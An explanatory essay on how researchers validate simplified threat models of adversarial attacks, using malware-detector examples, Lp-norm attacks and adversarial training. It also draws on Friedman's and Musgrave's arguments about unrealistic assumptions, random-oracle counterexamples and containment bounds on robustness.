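# Validating simplified threat models of adversarial attacks

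## What a simplified threat model is and what it is used for

An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make a machine-learning system go wrong. For example, a malware author might pad a malicious program with harmless code until a detector classifies it as safe. A vandal might put stickers on a stop sign so that a car's camera system reads it as a speed limit sign. An attacker might also slip doctored examples into a system's training data. The field of adversarial machine learning studies these attacks and the defences against them. It began with spam and malware filters and has expanded since the mid-2010s to images, text and network data.

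Most of the research relies on a simplified attack model, which replaces a real attacker with one that is easier to handle mathematically. The usual model lets the attacker change any number in the input, provided that the overall change is small. Researchers know that real attackers do not work this way, but defences built on the model still hold against some real attacks and fail against others. To find out which, researchers have to choose a target attack (the attack that the simplified model stands for) and validate the model by checking it against that attack.

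A simplified threat model is a simplified description of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) distinguishes untargeted attackers, who are content with any wrong answer, from targeted attackers, who need a particular wrong answer. Malware authors are targeted attackers because they need a malicious file to be classified as harmless and gain little from the opposite mistake.

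In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole system down to its parameters. In a black-box attack, at the other extreme, the attacker can at most send queries and read the answers. The US standards institute NIST (2025) calls black-box attacks the most practical, and explains that researchers study white-box attacks mainly to test a system against the worst case. In an adaptive attack, the designer knows the particular defence the attack faces. NIST lists six attacker capabilities, including control over training data, control over the inputs to a finished system, and query access. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) also includes the computing effort an attack requires.

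*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) argues that a defence without a threat model makes no claim that an experiment could usefully refute. An attacker with no limits can always win, for instance by corrupting the model's memory or swapping the picture for a different one. Once the defender has stated the limits, a successful attack within them breaks the defence. An attack outside them may show that the defence has little practical value, but it doesn't refute the defender's claim.

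### One file, from disk to numbers

A PDF file can carry a malicious script that runs as soon as someone opens the file. The file is a collection of objects that refer to one another, and after some tidying these references form a tree, with a path from the root to each object. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes a detector, SL2013, that uses these paths. It checks a file for the 6,087 paths that were most common in a collection of 658,763 PDFs, and records a 1 for each path that is present and a 0 for each that is absent. The classifier receives only this list.

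The files make up the problem space, which contains the real objects. The lists make up the feature space, which contains the numbers that a classifier receives after the conversion. A real attacker edits the file, while the simplified attacker flips entries in the list until the classifier's output changes to "benign".

That substitution loses a lot of information. The list doesn't record what the script is for, so two files can have identical lists even if the script works in one and crashes in the other. The path `/OpenAction/JS`, which leads to a script that runs when the file is opened, is an entry like any other. If the simplified attacker sets it to 0 and the verdict changes, the attack counts as a success, but a real attacker who removed that path would have deleted the malware's trigger.

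The list also cannot be reliably converted back to a file. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) points out that in most cases the conversion has no inverse, because several objects can share one list and some lists belong to no object. Even an attacker who knows which entries to change may not be able to change only those. For example, adding one system call to an Android app means adding valid parameters for it and importing the code it depends on, and these additions change other entries. Pierazzi and colleagues call the unplanned changes side-effect features. The attacker does not choose their direction, so they can push the verdict either way, and for software it is generally infeasible to compute their effect in advance.

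### The attacks and the defence as formulas

Write $x$ for the original list of features, $H$ for the classifier and $t$ for the verdict that the attacker wants. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, state the feature-space attack as a search for the nearest list with the wrong verdict:

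$$\min_{\hat{x}} \; D(x,\hat{x}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad H(\hat{x}) = t$$

The distance $D$ is usually an Lp norm of the change $\delta = \hat{x} - x$. Lp norms are a family of measures of the size of a change to a list of numbers:

$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

With $p=2$ this is ordinary straight-line distance. If one feature moves by 3 and another by 4, the L2 size of the change is 5. The L1 size is the sum, 7, and the L∞ size is the largest single movement, 4. Many researchers instead fix a budget $\epsilon$ for the size of the change and look for the most damaging change within it.

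For the problem-space attack, let $z$ be the real file and $\varphi$ the conversion into features, so that $x = \varphi(z)$. The attacker looks for a sequence $T$ of real edits, and Dyrmishi and colleagues write:

$$\min_{T \in \mathcal{T}} \; |T| \quad \text{subject to} \quad H(\varphi(T(z))) = t, \quad T(z) \models \gamma$$

Here $|T|$ is the number of edits, $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of edit sequences open to the attacker, and the last condition requires the edited file to satisfy a set of constraints $\gamma$. Most of the difficulty is in satisfying $\gamma$. Pierazzi and colleagues require that the object still function as intended, look plausible to a human inspector, and survive routine processing such as dead-code removal. Whether two programs behave identically is undecidable in general, so in practice an attacker runs tests and accepts a program that passes them. An attack that produces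 a working real object is called a realizable attack.

Hardening means training a model on attacked examples so that it resists attack. Its standard form is a min-max problem, in which $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters, $L$ for the size of its error, and $S$ for the set of changes that the attack model permits:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y) \Big]$$

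In the inner part of the formula, the attacker picks the permitted change that does the most damage for each training example $x$ with correct label $y$. In the outer part, the trainer sets the parameters to make this worst damage as small as possible on average. In practice, the attacker attacks the current model, the trainer trains it on the results, and the cycle repeats. Researchers measure the outcome with robust accuracy, the share of attacked examples that the model still classifies correctly, or attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attack achieves its goal.

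The simplified attack model enters this formula only through $S$. Vorobeychik notes in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Machine Learning* that the alternating procedure makes no assumption about where the attacked examples come from, and that even a model of human attackers could supply them. The mathematics of hardening therefore does not require an unrealistic attacker.

### Where the stand-in is false

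A constraint on distance alone lets an attack change each feature independently. Dyrmishi and colleagues give an example where features depend on each other, from the detection of botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers under one controller. A detector's features include the total number of bytes sent, the number of connections, and the number of bytes per connection, and the total must equal the product of the other two. Suppose 20 connections carry 300 bytes each, for a total of 6,000. If a feature-space attack raises the total to 6,100 and leaves the other features unchanged, the change is tiny, but the new values describe traffic that cannot exist.

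Adding such rules to the attack as extra constraints gives a constrained feature-space attack. This helps, but only with the rules someone knows to include. Pierazzi and colleagues also observe that it may be impossible to express some requirements on the real object in terms of the features, such as the requirement that a program be about as large as harmless programs usually are.

The other false assumption is that small changes preserve what an input is or does and large ones do not. This makes some sense for photographs, since a picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat if its pixels barely change, and the classifier should give the same answer. It makes very little sense for malware. Tong and colleagues note that an attacker can insert any number of no-ops, instructions that do nothing, which is a large change by an Lp norm but leaves the malware working. Removing a single JavaScript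 tag is a minimal change but may disable it. They call a feature conserved if an attacker cannot change it on its own without breaking the attack's function. `/OpenAction/JS` is likely to be conserved in a file that depends on it, while `/Type` is not, because that path plays no part in the malicious behaviour.

Vorobeychik doubts that the choice of norm reflects any analysis of attackers. Security research has tended to use L1 or L2, and vision research L2 or L∞. He attributes the difference largely to the habits of the two research communities.

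These errors make the simplified attacker stronger than a real one in some ways and weaker in others, so the two can't be ranked by overall strength. The simplified attacker can change features freely, which no real attacker can do, but the size limit rules out changes that a malware author could make.

### Why researchers simplify anyway

The simplified threat model lets the attacker use gradients. A gradient gives, for every input number, how much the classifier's error would grow if that number changed slightly. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard feature-space attack, takes a small step in the direction that increases the error most, moves the result back inside the permitted set, and repeats. On images this directly produces a real attack, because the attacker can set each pixel at will. For a PDF, the gradient can at best be computed with respect to the list of features,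 because the conversion from file to list is not differentiable. The attacker therefore has to mutate files, select the ones the classifier scores as more benign, and produce new variants from those.

A simplified threat model also makes proofs possible. Under a precise size limit, the worst-case error is a definite quantity, and Carlini and colleagues defend the Lp model for this reason, though they call it highly limited. NIST lists two families of methods that rely on this precision: randomized smoothing, which evaluates a model's predictions under added noise, and formal verification of the model's output. Smoothing lowers accuracy, and verification requires heavy computation. A proof about "all PDF files that still work" would need a mathematical description of that set, which nobody has.

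Dyrmishi and colleagues also timed the attacks in their study and found that the realistic ones took 3.8 to 22,650 times as long per example as the fast, unrealistic attack on the same task.

| Task | Attack | Method | Seconds per example | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | DeepWordBug | Alters characters within words | 0.15 | 1 |
| Text | PWWS (realistic) | Replaces words with synonyms | 0.57 | 3.8 |
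| Text | TextFooler (realistic) | Replaces words with synonyms | 0.7 | 4.7 |
| Botnet traffic | PGD | Gradient steps on features | 0.12 | 1 |
| Botnet traffic | FENCE (realistic) | Gradient steps that keep features consistent | 0.95 | 7.9 |
| Windows malware | PGD | Gradient steps on features | 0.002 | 1 |
| Windows malware | MoEvA2 | Genetic search over features | 36 | 18,000 |
| Windows malware | AIMED (realistic) | Genetic search over real files | 45.3 | 22,650 |

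At these speeds, PGD generates a thousand malware examples in two seconds, while AIMED takes more than twelve hours, and hardening may need fresh examples in every round. Most of this gap seems to come from replacing gradients with genetic search rather than from working on real files. MoEvA2 also uses genetic search but doesn't work on real files, and Dyrmishi and colleagues class it as unrealistic for malware. AIMED, which does work on real files, takes only about a quarter longer than MoEvA2.

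Running time also excludes the work of setting up an attack. Standard software libraries include PGD, but a constrained attack needs a domain expert to write the constraints. An attack on malware detectors needs an isolated machine, because the researcher is handling live malware.

### Training, ranking and bounding

Whether a false model is good enough depends on its job, and attack models have at least three.

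The examples used to harden a detector can be completely unrealistic, as long as the finished detector withstands the target attack. Tong and colleagues test this by hardening one model with the simplified attack and another with the target attack, then running the target attack against both. If the first model holds up about as well as the second, the simplified attack is a good proxy for the target attack. This result covers only that one target attack. Extensibility, which Tong and colleagues call generalizability, is whether the validated attack model also predicts correctly for other attacks, domains and variations.

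Someone choosing between two detectors instead needs to rank them correctly. Suppose detector A keeps 60% robust accuracy under the simplified attack and detector B keeps 40%, while under the real attack they keep 30% and 20%. The simplified attack overstates both by a factor of two but still ranks them correctly. If the real figures were 30% and 35%, the ranking would be wrong, even though the estimates would be closer on average. An attack model used for ranking must preserve the order of the systems being compared, and a successful hardening experiment does not establish that it does. The comparison must also use the same threat model for every system. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of systems that act in the physical world, warns against comparing success rates across threat models or objectives, because a hidden trigger planted during training and a printed patch that degrades performance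 measure different risks.

Bounding the worst case is the most demanding use of a simplified threat model, and it arises even where nobody expects an attacker. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) gives the example of a self-driving car whose makers may want to know how badly it can fail, even though they don't believe anyone would try to crash it. Random testing is a poor way to find out. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of producing a failure. An attack searches for failures directly, but it gives only a lower bound on the worst-case error. If it succeeds on 30% of inputs, the worst-case error rate under that threat model is at least 30%, and a better attack might show that it is higher. An upper bound requires a proof or an exhaustive search. Applying that upper bound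 to the real attacker also requires containment, which means that the simplified attacker is allowed to do everything the real one can.

Carlini and colleagues accept that robustness to small Lp changes does not imply robustness to realistic attacks, but they say that a lack of Lp robustness almost certainly implies a lack of realistic robustness. This is plausible for images, since an attacker who can submit a digital image can set its pixels directly. It is much less safe to assume for files. Pierazzi and colleagues show that a feature-space attack does not guarantee a problem-space attack, because the edited feature list may describe no file that anyone could build. In that case, the detector's failure on the list does not correspond to a real attack.

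## The argument for judging an attack model by its predictions

Economists have long argued about whether false assumptions discredit a theory. Their models assume perfectly competitive markets and firms that know all their costs, though few people believe either exists. In 1953 Milton Friedman published the best-known defence of such models. He argued that economists should judge a theory by whether its predictions are accurate enough for the purpose at hand, and that comparing its assumptions with reality is not a separate test. If he is right, a simplified attack model could be wrong about attackers in all the ways described above and still deserve trust.

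### Friedman's falling ball

Friedman's main example is the law of falling bodies. In a vacuum, an object dropped from rest falls a distance of

$$s = \tfrac{1}{2} g t^2$$

where $t$ is the time in seconds and $g$ is about 32 feet per second squared, so it falls 64 feet in two seconds. Objects outside a laboratory fall through air, which at sea level presses with about 15 pounds per square inch. Whether 15 is close enough to zero depends on what is falling and how far. The formula is very accurate for a compact ball dropped from a roof, and wildly wrong for a feather. It also fails for a ball dropped from 30,000 feet, although the air is thinner up there and the assumption of a vacuum is closer to the truth. So a more realistic assumption can come with a worse prediction, and adding a few realistic constraints to an attack model need not make it predict better.

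Friedman concluded that the important work is to find out where the formula holds and how large its errors are elsewhere. He counted this list of circumstances as part of the hypothesis. He also noted that a more general theory that includes air resistance may not be worth the extra effort. Researchers who harden malware detectors face the same choice, since realistic attacks are much slower than simplified ones.

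He applied the same reasoning to people. A model that assumes expert billiard players solve equations of motion would predict their shots well, even though they don't solve them, because players who couldn't reach roughly the same result some other way would not be experts. Similarly, firms that set prices by habit may behave as if they maximized profit, since those that fall too far short of the maximum tend to go out of business. A malware author who has never heard of gradients might also find the same weak points as a gradient attack, by altering a file and resubmitting it until the scanner passes it. On Friedman's view, only an experiment can settle whether this happens.

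A correct prediction can come from worthless premises. Caamaño Alegre (2020), in *Controversies on the Empirical Significance of Auxiliary Assumptions*, discusses an example from the economist Tony Lawson: if all polar bears eat snow, and all snow-eaters are white, then all polar bears are white. The conclusion is true, but it gives no reason to rely on the premises for any other animal. Similarly, an attack model's correct predictions about one detector might give no reason to rely on its assumptions for another.

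### Musgrave's three kinds of assumption

Friedman claimed that "the more significant the theory, the more unrealistic the assumptions". The philosopher Alan Musgrave replied in *'Unreal Assumptions' in Economic Theory* (1981) that Friedman had failed to distinguish three kinds of assumption. A negligibility assumption states that some factor has too little effect on the result to matter. A domain assumption states where the theory applies. A heuristic assumption is a temporary simplification that makes the theory easier to develop.

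The same sentence can express any of these kinds of assumption. In Musgrave's example, as Caamaño Alegre explains it, "assume that the budget is balanced" may mean that an unbalanced budget would make no detectable difference, that the theory covers only balanced budgets, or that a later version will drop the assumption. For the ball dropped from a roof, "assume a vacuum" is a negligibility assumption, meaning that air resistance barely affects the ball's fall, which is true even though there is no vacuum.

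The philosopher Uskali Mäki, in *The truth of false idealizations in modeling*, adds that whether a factor is negligible depends on the model's purpose as well as on the facts. Ignoring foreign trade is safer in a model of the US economy than in one of Finland's, and safer in a rough forecast than in a precise one. Likewise, an attack model could be good enough for ranking two detectors but useless for estimating how often either fails.

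Two assumptions of the usual attack model can be sorted in this way:

| Assumption | As a negligibility assumption | As a domain assumption | As a heuristic assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker can change each feature independently | Ignoring the links between features hardly affects how well the hardened detector resists the target attack | The model covers only inputs whose numbers an attacker can set one by one | Researchers start with free features and add constraints later |
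| The total change is small in an Lp norm | Larger changes would hardly affect how well the defence performs | The model covers only attackers who have to keep the change small | Researchers start with small changes because they are easy to evaluate |

Independent change works as a domain assumption for digital images, where the attacker can set each pixel separately, but not for PDF files or botnet traffic. Anyone who uses it for those is claiming that the links between features are negligible, and a hardening experiment can test that claim.

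Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) write in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended Lp attacks as a toy problem. It would be easy to evaluate, and they hoped its solutions would carry over to other problems. The size limit was therefore a heuristic assumption. But many later papers presented defences against small changes as improvements in security, which requires the limit to be a true negligibility or domain assumption.

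Musgrave conjectured that assumptions drift in the other direction. Under criticism, a negligibility assumption becomes a domain assumption and then a mere heuristic, without anyone noticing. This drift isn't always bad. Newton at first neglected the planets' pull on one another, and when astronomical observations became more precise, he turned this assumption into a first step towards a theory that included those forces. The problem with the size limit is that people gave it a stronger meaning without the evidence to support it.

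Mäki's analysis also shows why convenience can't provide that evidence. "The Lp limit makes the mathematics tractable" is true, but it only explains why researchers adopt the limit. It gives no information about what attackers do or how much the omitted attacks matter.

### The random oracle in cryptography

Cryptographers have relied on a false assumption of this kind about hash functions since the 1990s. A hash function is a short public program that turns an input of any length into a string of fixed length. SHA-256, for example, produces 256 bits. Many encryption and signature schemes use a hash function, and it is often hard to prove them secure with the actual program.

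The random oracle model replaces the hash function with an imaginary box that everyone can query, including the attacker. For each new input, the box picks an output uniformly at random, and it returns the same output if the input is submitted again. The only way to learn anything about an output is to submit its input. Under this assumption, designers can often prove that anyone who breaks their scheme could also solve a problem believed to be hard, such as factoring a large number.

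No real hash function behaves like this. Even with inputs limited to 256 bits, a random function would need a table of $2^{256}$ entries of 256 bits each, or $2^{264}$ bits, while the code of SHA-256 fits on a page or two. That code also fixes every output in advance, and because it is public, an attacker can study how it computes them.

Bellare and Rogaway, who formulated the random oracle method, warned that a proof in the random oracle model does not guarantee the security of an implementation. In *The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited*, Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi prove that some encryption and signature schemes are secure with a random oracle but insecure with any real function in its place. This refuted the belief, held by many cryptographers, that a proof in the model at least ruled out structural flaws in a scheme.

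In simplified form, the proof adds a trap to a secure signature scheme. Before signing a message, the signer runs it as a program, with the message as its own input. If the program outputs the hash of the message, the signer reveals the secret key. The trap is harmless when the hash function is a random oracle, because nobody can write a program that predicts a random output. But if the hash function is SHA-256, an attacker can submit the code of SHA-256 as the message and receive the key.

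The paper calls its schemes "unnatural" because nobody would build a signature scheme with such a trap. Its theorem shows that a random-oracle proof is never enough by itself to establish that a scheme is secure, but it does not show that ordinary schemes with such proofs are insecure.

Schemes with random-oracle proofs have a good record in practice, with exceptions. The encryption scheme RSA-OAEP and the signature scheme RSA-PSS both have such proofs and have been in published standards for more than twenty years. No publicly known attack breaks either by exploiting the difference between the hash function and a random oracle, though many skilled people have had reason to look for one.

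But a much simpler scheme failed, even though it is secure with a random oracle. It authenticates a message by hashing a secret key followed by the message. Some real hash functions, including MD5 and SHA-256, process their input block by block and output their internal state after the last block. Anyone who sees the hash can therefore resume the computation and produce a valid hash for a longer message without knowing the key. In 2009 Thai Duong and Juliano Rizzo showed that they could forge requests to the photo site Flickr this way.

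In 2025 Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov attacked a more sophisticated target, a type of proof system that lets a computer check the result of a long computation without repeating it. The system uses hash outputs in place of random challenges from the checker. For any choice of hash function, they can construct a computation for which the system accepts a proof of a false result. This brings the 1990s counterexample much closer to practice, but the attacker must be able to choose the program that performs the computation.

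In Musgrave's terms, the random oracle model makes a negligibility assumption, namely that replacing the oracle with a real hash function does not affect security. This seems to hold for RSA-OAEP and RSA-PSS, but it was false for Flickr. The hash function is not a random oracle in any of these cases, so nobody could have used that fact to tell where the negligibility assumption would hold.

### Attackers react

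An attacker who learns how a defence works may change tactics, whereas publishing the formula for a falling ball doesn't change how it falls. Gilmer and colleagues describe adversarial robustness as an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target for optimization.

How well a defender can prepare depends heavily on who moves first. An attack procedure that doesn't depend on the defender's model produces a fixed distribution of inputs, which the defender can sample and train on. If the attacker instead builds the attack around the finished defence, there is no fixed distribution to learn from. Several methods for detecting adversarial images looked successful until Carlini and Wagner designed attacks against them. An attack model validated only against the first kind of attacker may fail as soon as someone relies on it, and experiments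 with adaptive attackers have measured how badly.

Friedman's selection argument also works against the defender. Firms that don't maximize profit disappear, so the surviving firms resemble the model. But attackers will repeat the attacks that get through, which are the ones a defence handles badly, so the attacks in circulation will resemble the model less and less.

How quickly this happens depends on how much attackers stand to gain. Gilmer and colleagues note that malware detectors can be useful against known malware whose unsophisticated writers have little incentive to evade detection. They also praise a spam filter that Sculley, Wachman and Brodley designed to resist deliberately misspelled words. The design made sense because spammers were misspelling words at the time, even though the filter could not stop every possible attack. In both cases the prediction is about current attackers,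 and someone has to keep checking it.

### Claims that no observation could refute

Friedman's test requires predictions that can turn out wrong. In a 2017 review of security as a science, Cormac Herley and Paul van Oorschot argue that many security claims don't meet this requirement. An attack can show that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure, because the next attack might succeed. So no evidence can refute the claim "a detector is insecure unless its makers trained it on realistic attacks", because the claimant can always reply that nobody has broken the detector yet.

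The defender can make a similar move by stating limits that real attackers never respect. The claim can still be refuted in the laboratory, but nothing that happens to the deployed system counts against it. Musgrave made this point about economic theories, arguing that those with less realistic domain assumptions are less testable and hence less significant.

A useful claim about an attack model has to specify the target attack and a result that would count as failure. For example, an afternoon of testing could disprove the claim that "a detector hardened with this model will stop at least 80% of the files that this PDF attack produces in 1,000 attempts."

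### The standard rules and their critics

Gilmer and colleagues examined the rules that most papers on defences against small changes used in 2018. Under these rules, the attacker receives a random example from the data, must keep any change within an Lp limit, and wins if the classifier makes an error. The closest realistic counterpart would require the attacker to make changes that a human could not notice. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers face this requirement and found no compelling example.

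Real attackers usually have more freedom. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, because the viewers are on the attacker's side and don't mind. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over without knowing any machine learning. The Lp norm is also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting an image by one pixel is barely visible, but it changes most images by a large amount in any Lp norm.

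Friedman could have dismissed part of this critique as a complaint about unrealistic assumptions. The stop sign example is a more serious objection, because it suggests that the model makes predictions about the wrong event. Even if a classifier resists every small change to a sign, we learn little about attacks on the intersection.

Gilmer and colleagues also tested a prediction. For MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, they took the best available defence, which had withstood many attacks within an L∞ limit of 0.3. They then let an attacker change the background pixels by any amount, but not the digit or its immediate surroundings. A person could still read every digit, but the defence's robust accuracy fell to 0%. A cruder attack drew a line across the image at random and needed a median of six queries to cause an error. Handwritten digits are a very simple test case, and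 Gilmer and colleagues designed both attacks to ignore the limit. Still, the defence's robustness within the limit did not extend to other changes that leave the digit readable.

In their simplest attack, the attacker submits unmodified examples and waits for the classifier to make a mistake. Many of the defences they reviewed increased the error rate on ordinary examples, which made the defended model more vulnerable to this attack than an undefended one. Whether such a defence is worth using depends on how often the assumed attacker appears. For one defence, adversarial logit pairing, the undefended model would be the better choice if the assumed attacks occurred less than 7.1% of the time.

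Goodfellow co-authored the critique but disagreed with part of it. He argues that the number of possible errors matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily and repeat them reliably. He also defends research on small changes as basic research that can reveal how neural networks work and may later have implications for security. The critique also gives researchers the option of presenting such work as a contribution to machine learning, without the security claim.

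This is a good defence of the research. A researcher who studies small changes for insight doesn't need a realistic attacker, but then can't cite the results as evidence that a deployed system is safe. Gilmer and colleagues judged that, by 2018, solutions to the toy problem had not carried over as originally hoped. Experiments in each domain are needed to establish whether that hope fails everywhere.

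### How far a successful test reaches

Friedman's argument justifies relying on a false attack model only under conditions where someone has compared its predictions with the target attack. Those conditions include the type of detector, the attacker's knowledge, and what the model is used for. In Friedman's example of falling bodies, dropping balls from rooftops, however often, would not have revealed the formula's error at 30,000 feet. Anyone who wants to use an attack model under new conditions therefore has to test it under those conditions, and how many tests are enough is partly a statistical question.

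Gilmer and colleagues suggest one easy way to begin, which is to leave a whole family of changes out of training and see whether the defence still resists it. The failures of the random oracle model suggest looking first at what a model leaves out. The Flickr attack, for example, used the internal structure of the hash function, which the random oracle model omits. For a detector hardened with small, independent changes to its features, the equivalent would be an attack that makes large changes to the file while keeping it functional.

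## Mathematical conditions under which robustness carries over

In one situation, a defender doesn't have to test the real attack at all. Let $S(x)$ be the set of inputs that the simplified attacker can produce from an original input $x$, and let $R(x)$ be the set that the real attacker can produce, both written as lists of features. Containment means that $R(x) \subseteq S(x)$ for every $x$. If a classifier is right about everything in $S(x)$, it is then also right about everything in $R(x)$. The same holds on average. With $\ell$ for the size of the error that classifier $f$ makes on an input with correct label $y$,

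$$\mathbb{E}\max_{x' \in R(x)} \ell(f(x'),y) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\max_{x' \in S(x)} \ell(f(x'),y)$$

The guarantee holds even if most of $S(x)$ describes files that nobody could build. Those files make the test harsher than necessary, so a defender might reject a good detector or sacrifice accuracy on ordinary files.

Containment often fails, even between two standard attack models. Each photograph in the CIFAR-10 dataset consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. An L∞ limit of 8/255 lets an attacker change every number by about 0.03, for a total L2 change of 1.74. An L2 limit of 0.5 forbids that change but allows a single number to move by 0.5, about sixteen times the L∞ limit. Neither set of allowed changes contains the other, so robustness within one does not guarantee robustness within the other.

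The guarantee also requires the classifier to classify every input in $S(x)$ correctly. Hardening doesn't establish that, because its search for attacks may miss the worst ones. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, hardened a network for handwritten digits with gradient-based L1, L2 and L∞ attacks. The network seemed to resist all three, but its accuracy fell to 52% when they used attacks that don't rely on gradients. It had learned to make its gradients uninformative, a failure known as gradient masking, so the search no longer found the L1 and L2 attacks that still worked.

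*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) explicitly assumes containment, meaning that attacks stay within a fixed distance of the original input. Let $A$ be the share of original inputs for which the model behaves correctly everywhere within that distance. Attacks that meet the assumption then succeed at most $1-A$ of the time. This bound does not cover jailbreaks, which get a model to produce output it should refuse, or prompt injections, which hide instructions in text that the model reads, because both go beyond that distance.

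If a share $p$ of attacks leaves the ball, the bound on the attack success rate weakens to $(1-A)+p$. With $A = 90\%$ and $p = 5\%$, at most 15% of attacks succeed. But if attackers adapt, $p$ can approach 100%, which makes the bound useless.

### A detector with two features

Suppose a malware detector multiplies two features by the weights 0.6 and 0.8 and adds the results. It flags a file whose total is above a threshold, and a certain malicious file scores 5 above it. An attacker who changes the features by $\delta = (\delta_1, \delta_2)$ changes the score by

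$$0.6\,\delta_1 + 0.8\,\delta_2$$

The weight vector has length 1, because $0.6^2 + 0.8^2 = 1$. A change of L2 length $r$ can therefore lower the score by at most $r$, so every change shorter than 5 fails. The shortest change that brings the score down to the threshold is $(-3,-4)$, which has length 5.

| Change | L2 length | Effect on score | Remaining margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−3, −3) | 4.24 | −4.2 | 0.8 | Inside the ball, fails |
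| (−10, +6) | 11.66 | −1.2 | 3.8 | Far outside the ball, fails |
| (−6, −3) | 6.71 | −6.0 | −1.0 | Outside the ball, evades |

The change $(-10,+6)$ shows that containment is sufficient but not necessary. It is more than twice the allowed length, but the increase in the second feature cancels most of the benefit of reducing the first. A real attacker might be limited to such changes if every edit that removes a suspicious element also adds another. The detector would then resist this attacker even though the L2 model does not contain the attack.

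Robustness requires only that no available change lowers the score by 5 or more. The ball is one region that meets this requirement. To rely on the rest of the safe region, one has to know how large a change the attacker can make, because the same edit made five times as large, $(-50,+30)$, lowers the score by 6 and evades the detector.

### Shared direction

Hardening changes the detector, so an attack model can also be useful if it changes the detector in the right way. Suppose the trainer modifies a malicious example $x$ by $\delta_S$, using the simplified attack, and takes one training step. For a linear detector with weights $w$, a typical step adds a small multiple $c$ of the attacked example to the weights. If a real attacker later makes the change $\delta_R$, its effect on the score is

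$$w_{\text{new}} \cdot \delta_R = w\cdot\delta_R + c\,(x\cdot\delta_R) + c\,(\delta_S\cdot\delta_R)$$

The middle term would be there even if the trainer had used the unmodified file. The last term comes from the simulated attack. It is positive when the angle between the two changes is less than 90 degrees. The simulated attack then makes the real one less effective, even if the real one lies outside the modelled set.

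In the example above, the product of the simulated attack $(-3,-4)$ and the real attack $(-6,-3)$ is $18+12=30$, so the training step helps against the real attack even though it lies outside the ball. But if the simulated attack follows an L∞ limit and makes the change $(-4,-4)$, its product with a different real attack, $(+6,-5)$, is $-24+20=-4$. This real attack lowers the original score by only 0.4, and training on the simulated attack makes it more effective.

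This calculation covers one training step on one example. In a neural network, the most damaging direction varies between inputs and shifts during training, so a shared direction is a reason to expect protection but doesn't guarantee it. A shared direction may help explain Dyrmishi and colleagues' finding that hardening a model on impossible botnet traffic also protected it against realistic attacks.

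### Preserved ranking

A simplified attack only has to rank defences correctly to be useful for choosing between them. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, report results that can be used to check this. They hardened three types of image network on CIFAR-10 with L∞ changes of up to 8/255, then tested them on stronger attacks. In each stronger test below, the attacker could use either the original attack or the new one.

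| Network | L∞ 8/255 (used in training) | L∞ 12/255 | L2 limit of 1 | Slight warping of the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 49.86% | 28.73% | 20.89% | 2.28% |
| ResNet-18 | 47.47% | 28.09% | 24.94% | 4.38% |
| VGG-16 | 44.36% | 26.14% | 30.82% | 7.31% |

The ranking stays the same when the L∞ limit rises to 12/255, although the top two networks are so close that another training run might swap them. The L2 and warping attacks both reverse the ranking, so the network that scores best on the training attack is the worst of the three against these two attacks. Three networks are too few to establish a general pattern.

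With more systems, researchers can use a rank correlation to measure how well two rankings agree, as some have done for language models. Agreement can still be poor across many models. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) cites a 2020 finding by Taori and colleagues that, for image models trained from scratch, robustness to artificial corruptions correlated only weakly with robustness to natural changes in the data.

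### A theory of unforeseen attacks

Dai and colleagues also developed a theory for cases where containment fails. They call the attack model used in training the source, $S$, and the one the attacker actually uses the target, $T$. If $T$ lies inside $S$, the attacker is foreseen, and the containment argument applies. Their theory deals with an unforeseen attacker, who can do everything in $S$ and more. Real attackers usually can't do everything in $S$, but the theory can still cover them if $T$ combines the real attacks with those in $S$. A bound on the error under this $T$ is also a bound on the error under the real attacks.

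Let $L_S$ and $L_T$ be the expected worst-case errors under the two attack models. The aim is to limit the gap $L_T - L_S$, the extra error the defender didn't train for.

Dai and colleagues split the classifier into a feature extractor $h$, which turns the input into internal features, and a top classifier $g$, which turns those features into an answer. The variation of the extractor is the largest distance that an attacker can create between two versions of the same input, measured in the internal features and averaged over inputs:

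$$V(h,N) = \mathbb{E}\max_{x_1,x_2 \in N(x)} \|h(x_1)-h(x_2)\|_2$$

Here $N$ is either attack model. If an attacker can barely move the internal features, the answer can't change much. More precisely, suppose that $g$ magnifies distances by at most a factor $\sigma$ and the error measure magnifies them by at most $\rho$. Compare the worst input in the target set with the original input. Their internal features can't be further apart than the maximum in the formula, so their errors differ by at most $\rho\sigma$ times that distance. The original input also belongs to the source set, so its error is no larger than the worst source error. Averaging over inputs gives

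$$L_T - L_S \le \rho\,\sigma\,V(h,T)$$

The defender can't calculate $V(h,T)$ without knowing the target attack, but can calculate $V(h,S)$. An expansion function $s$ connects the two. It must be increasing, approach 0 as its input does, and satisfy

$$V(h,T) \le s\big(V(h,S)\big)$$

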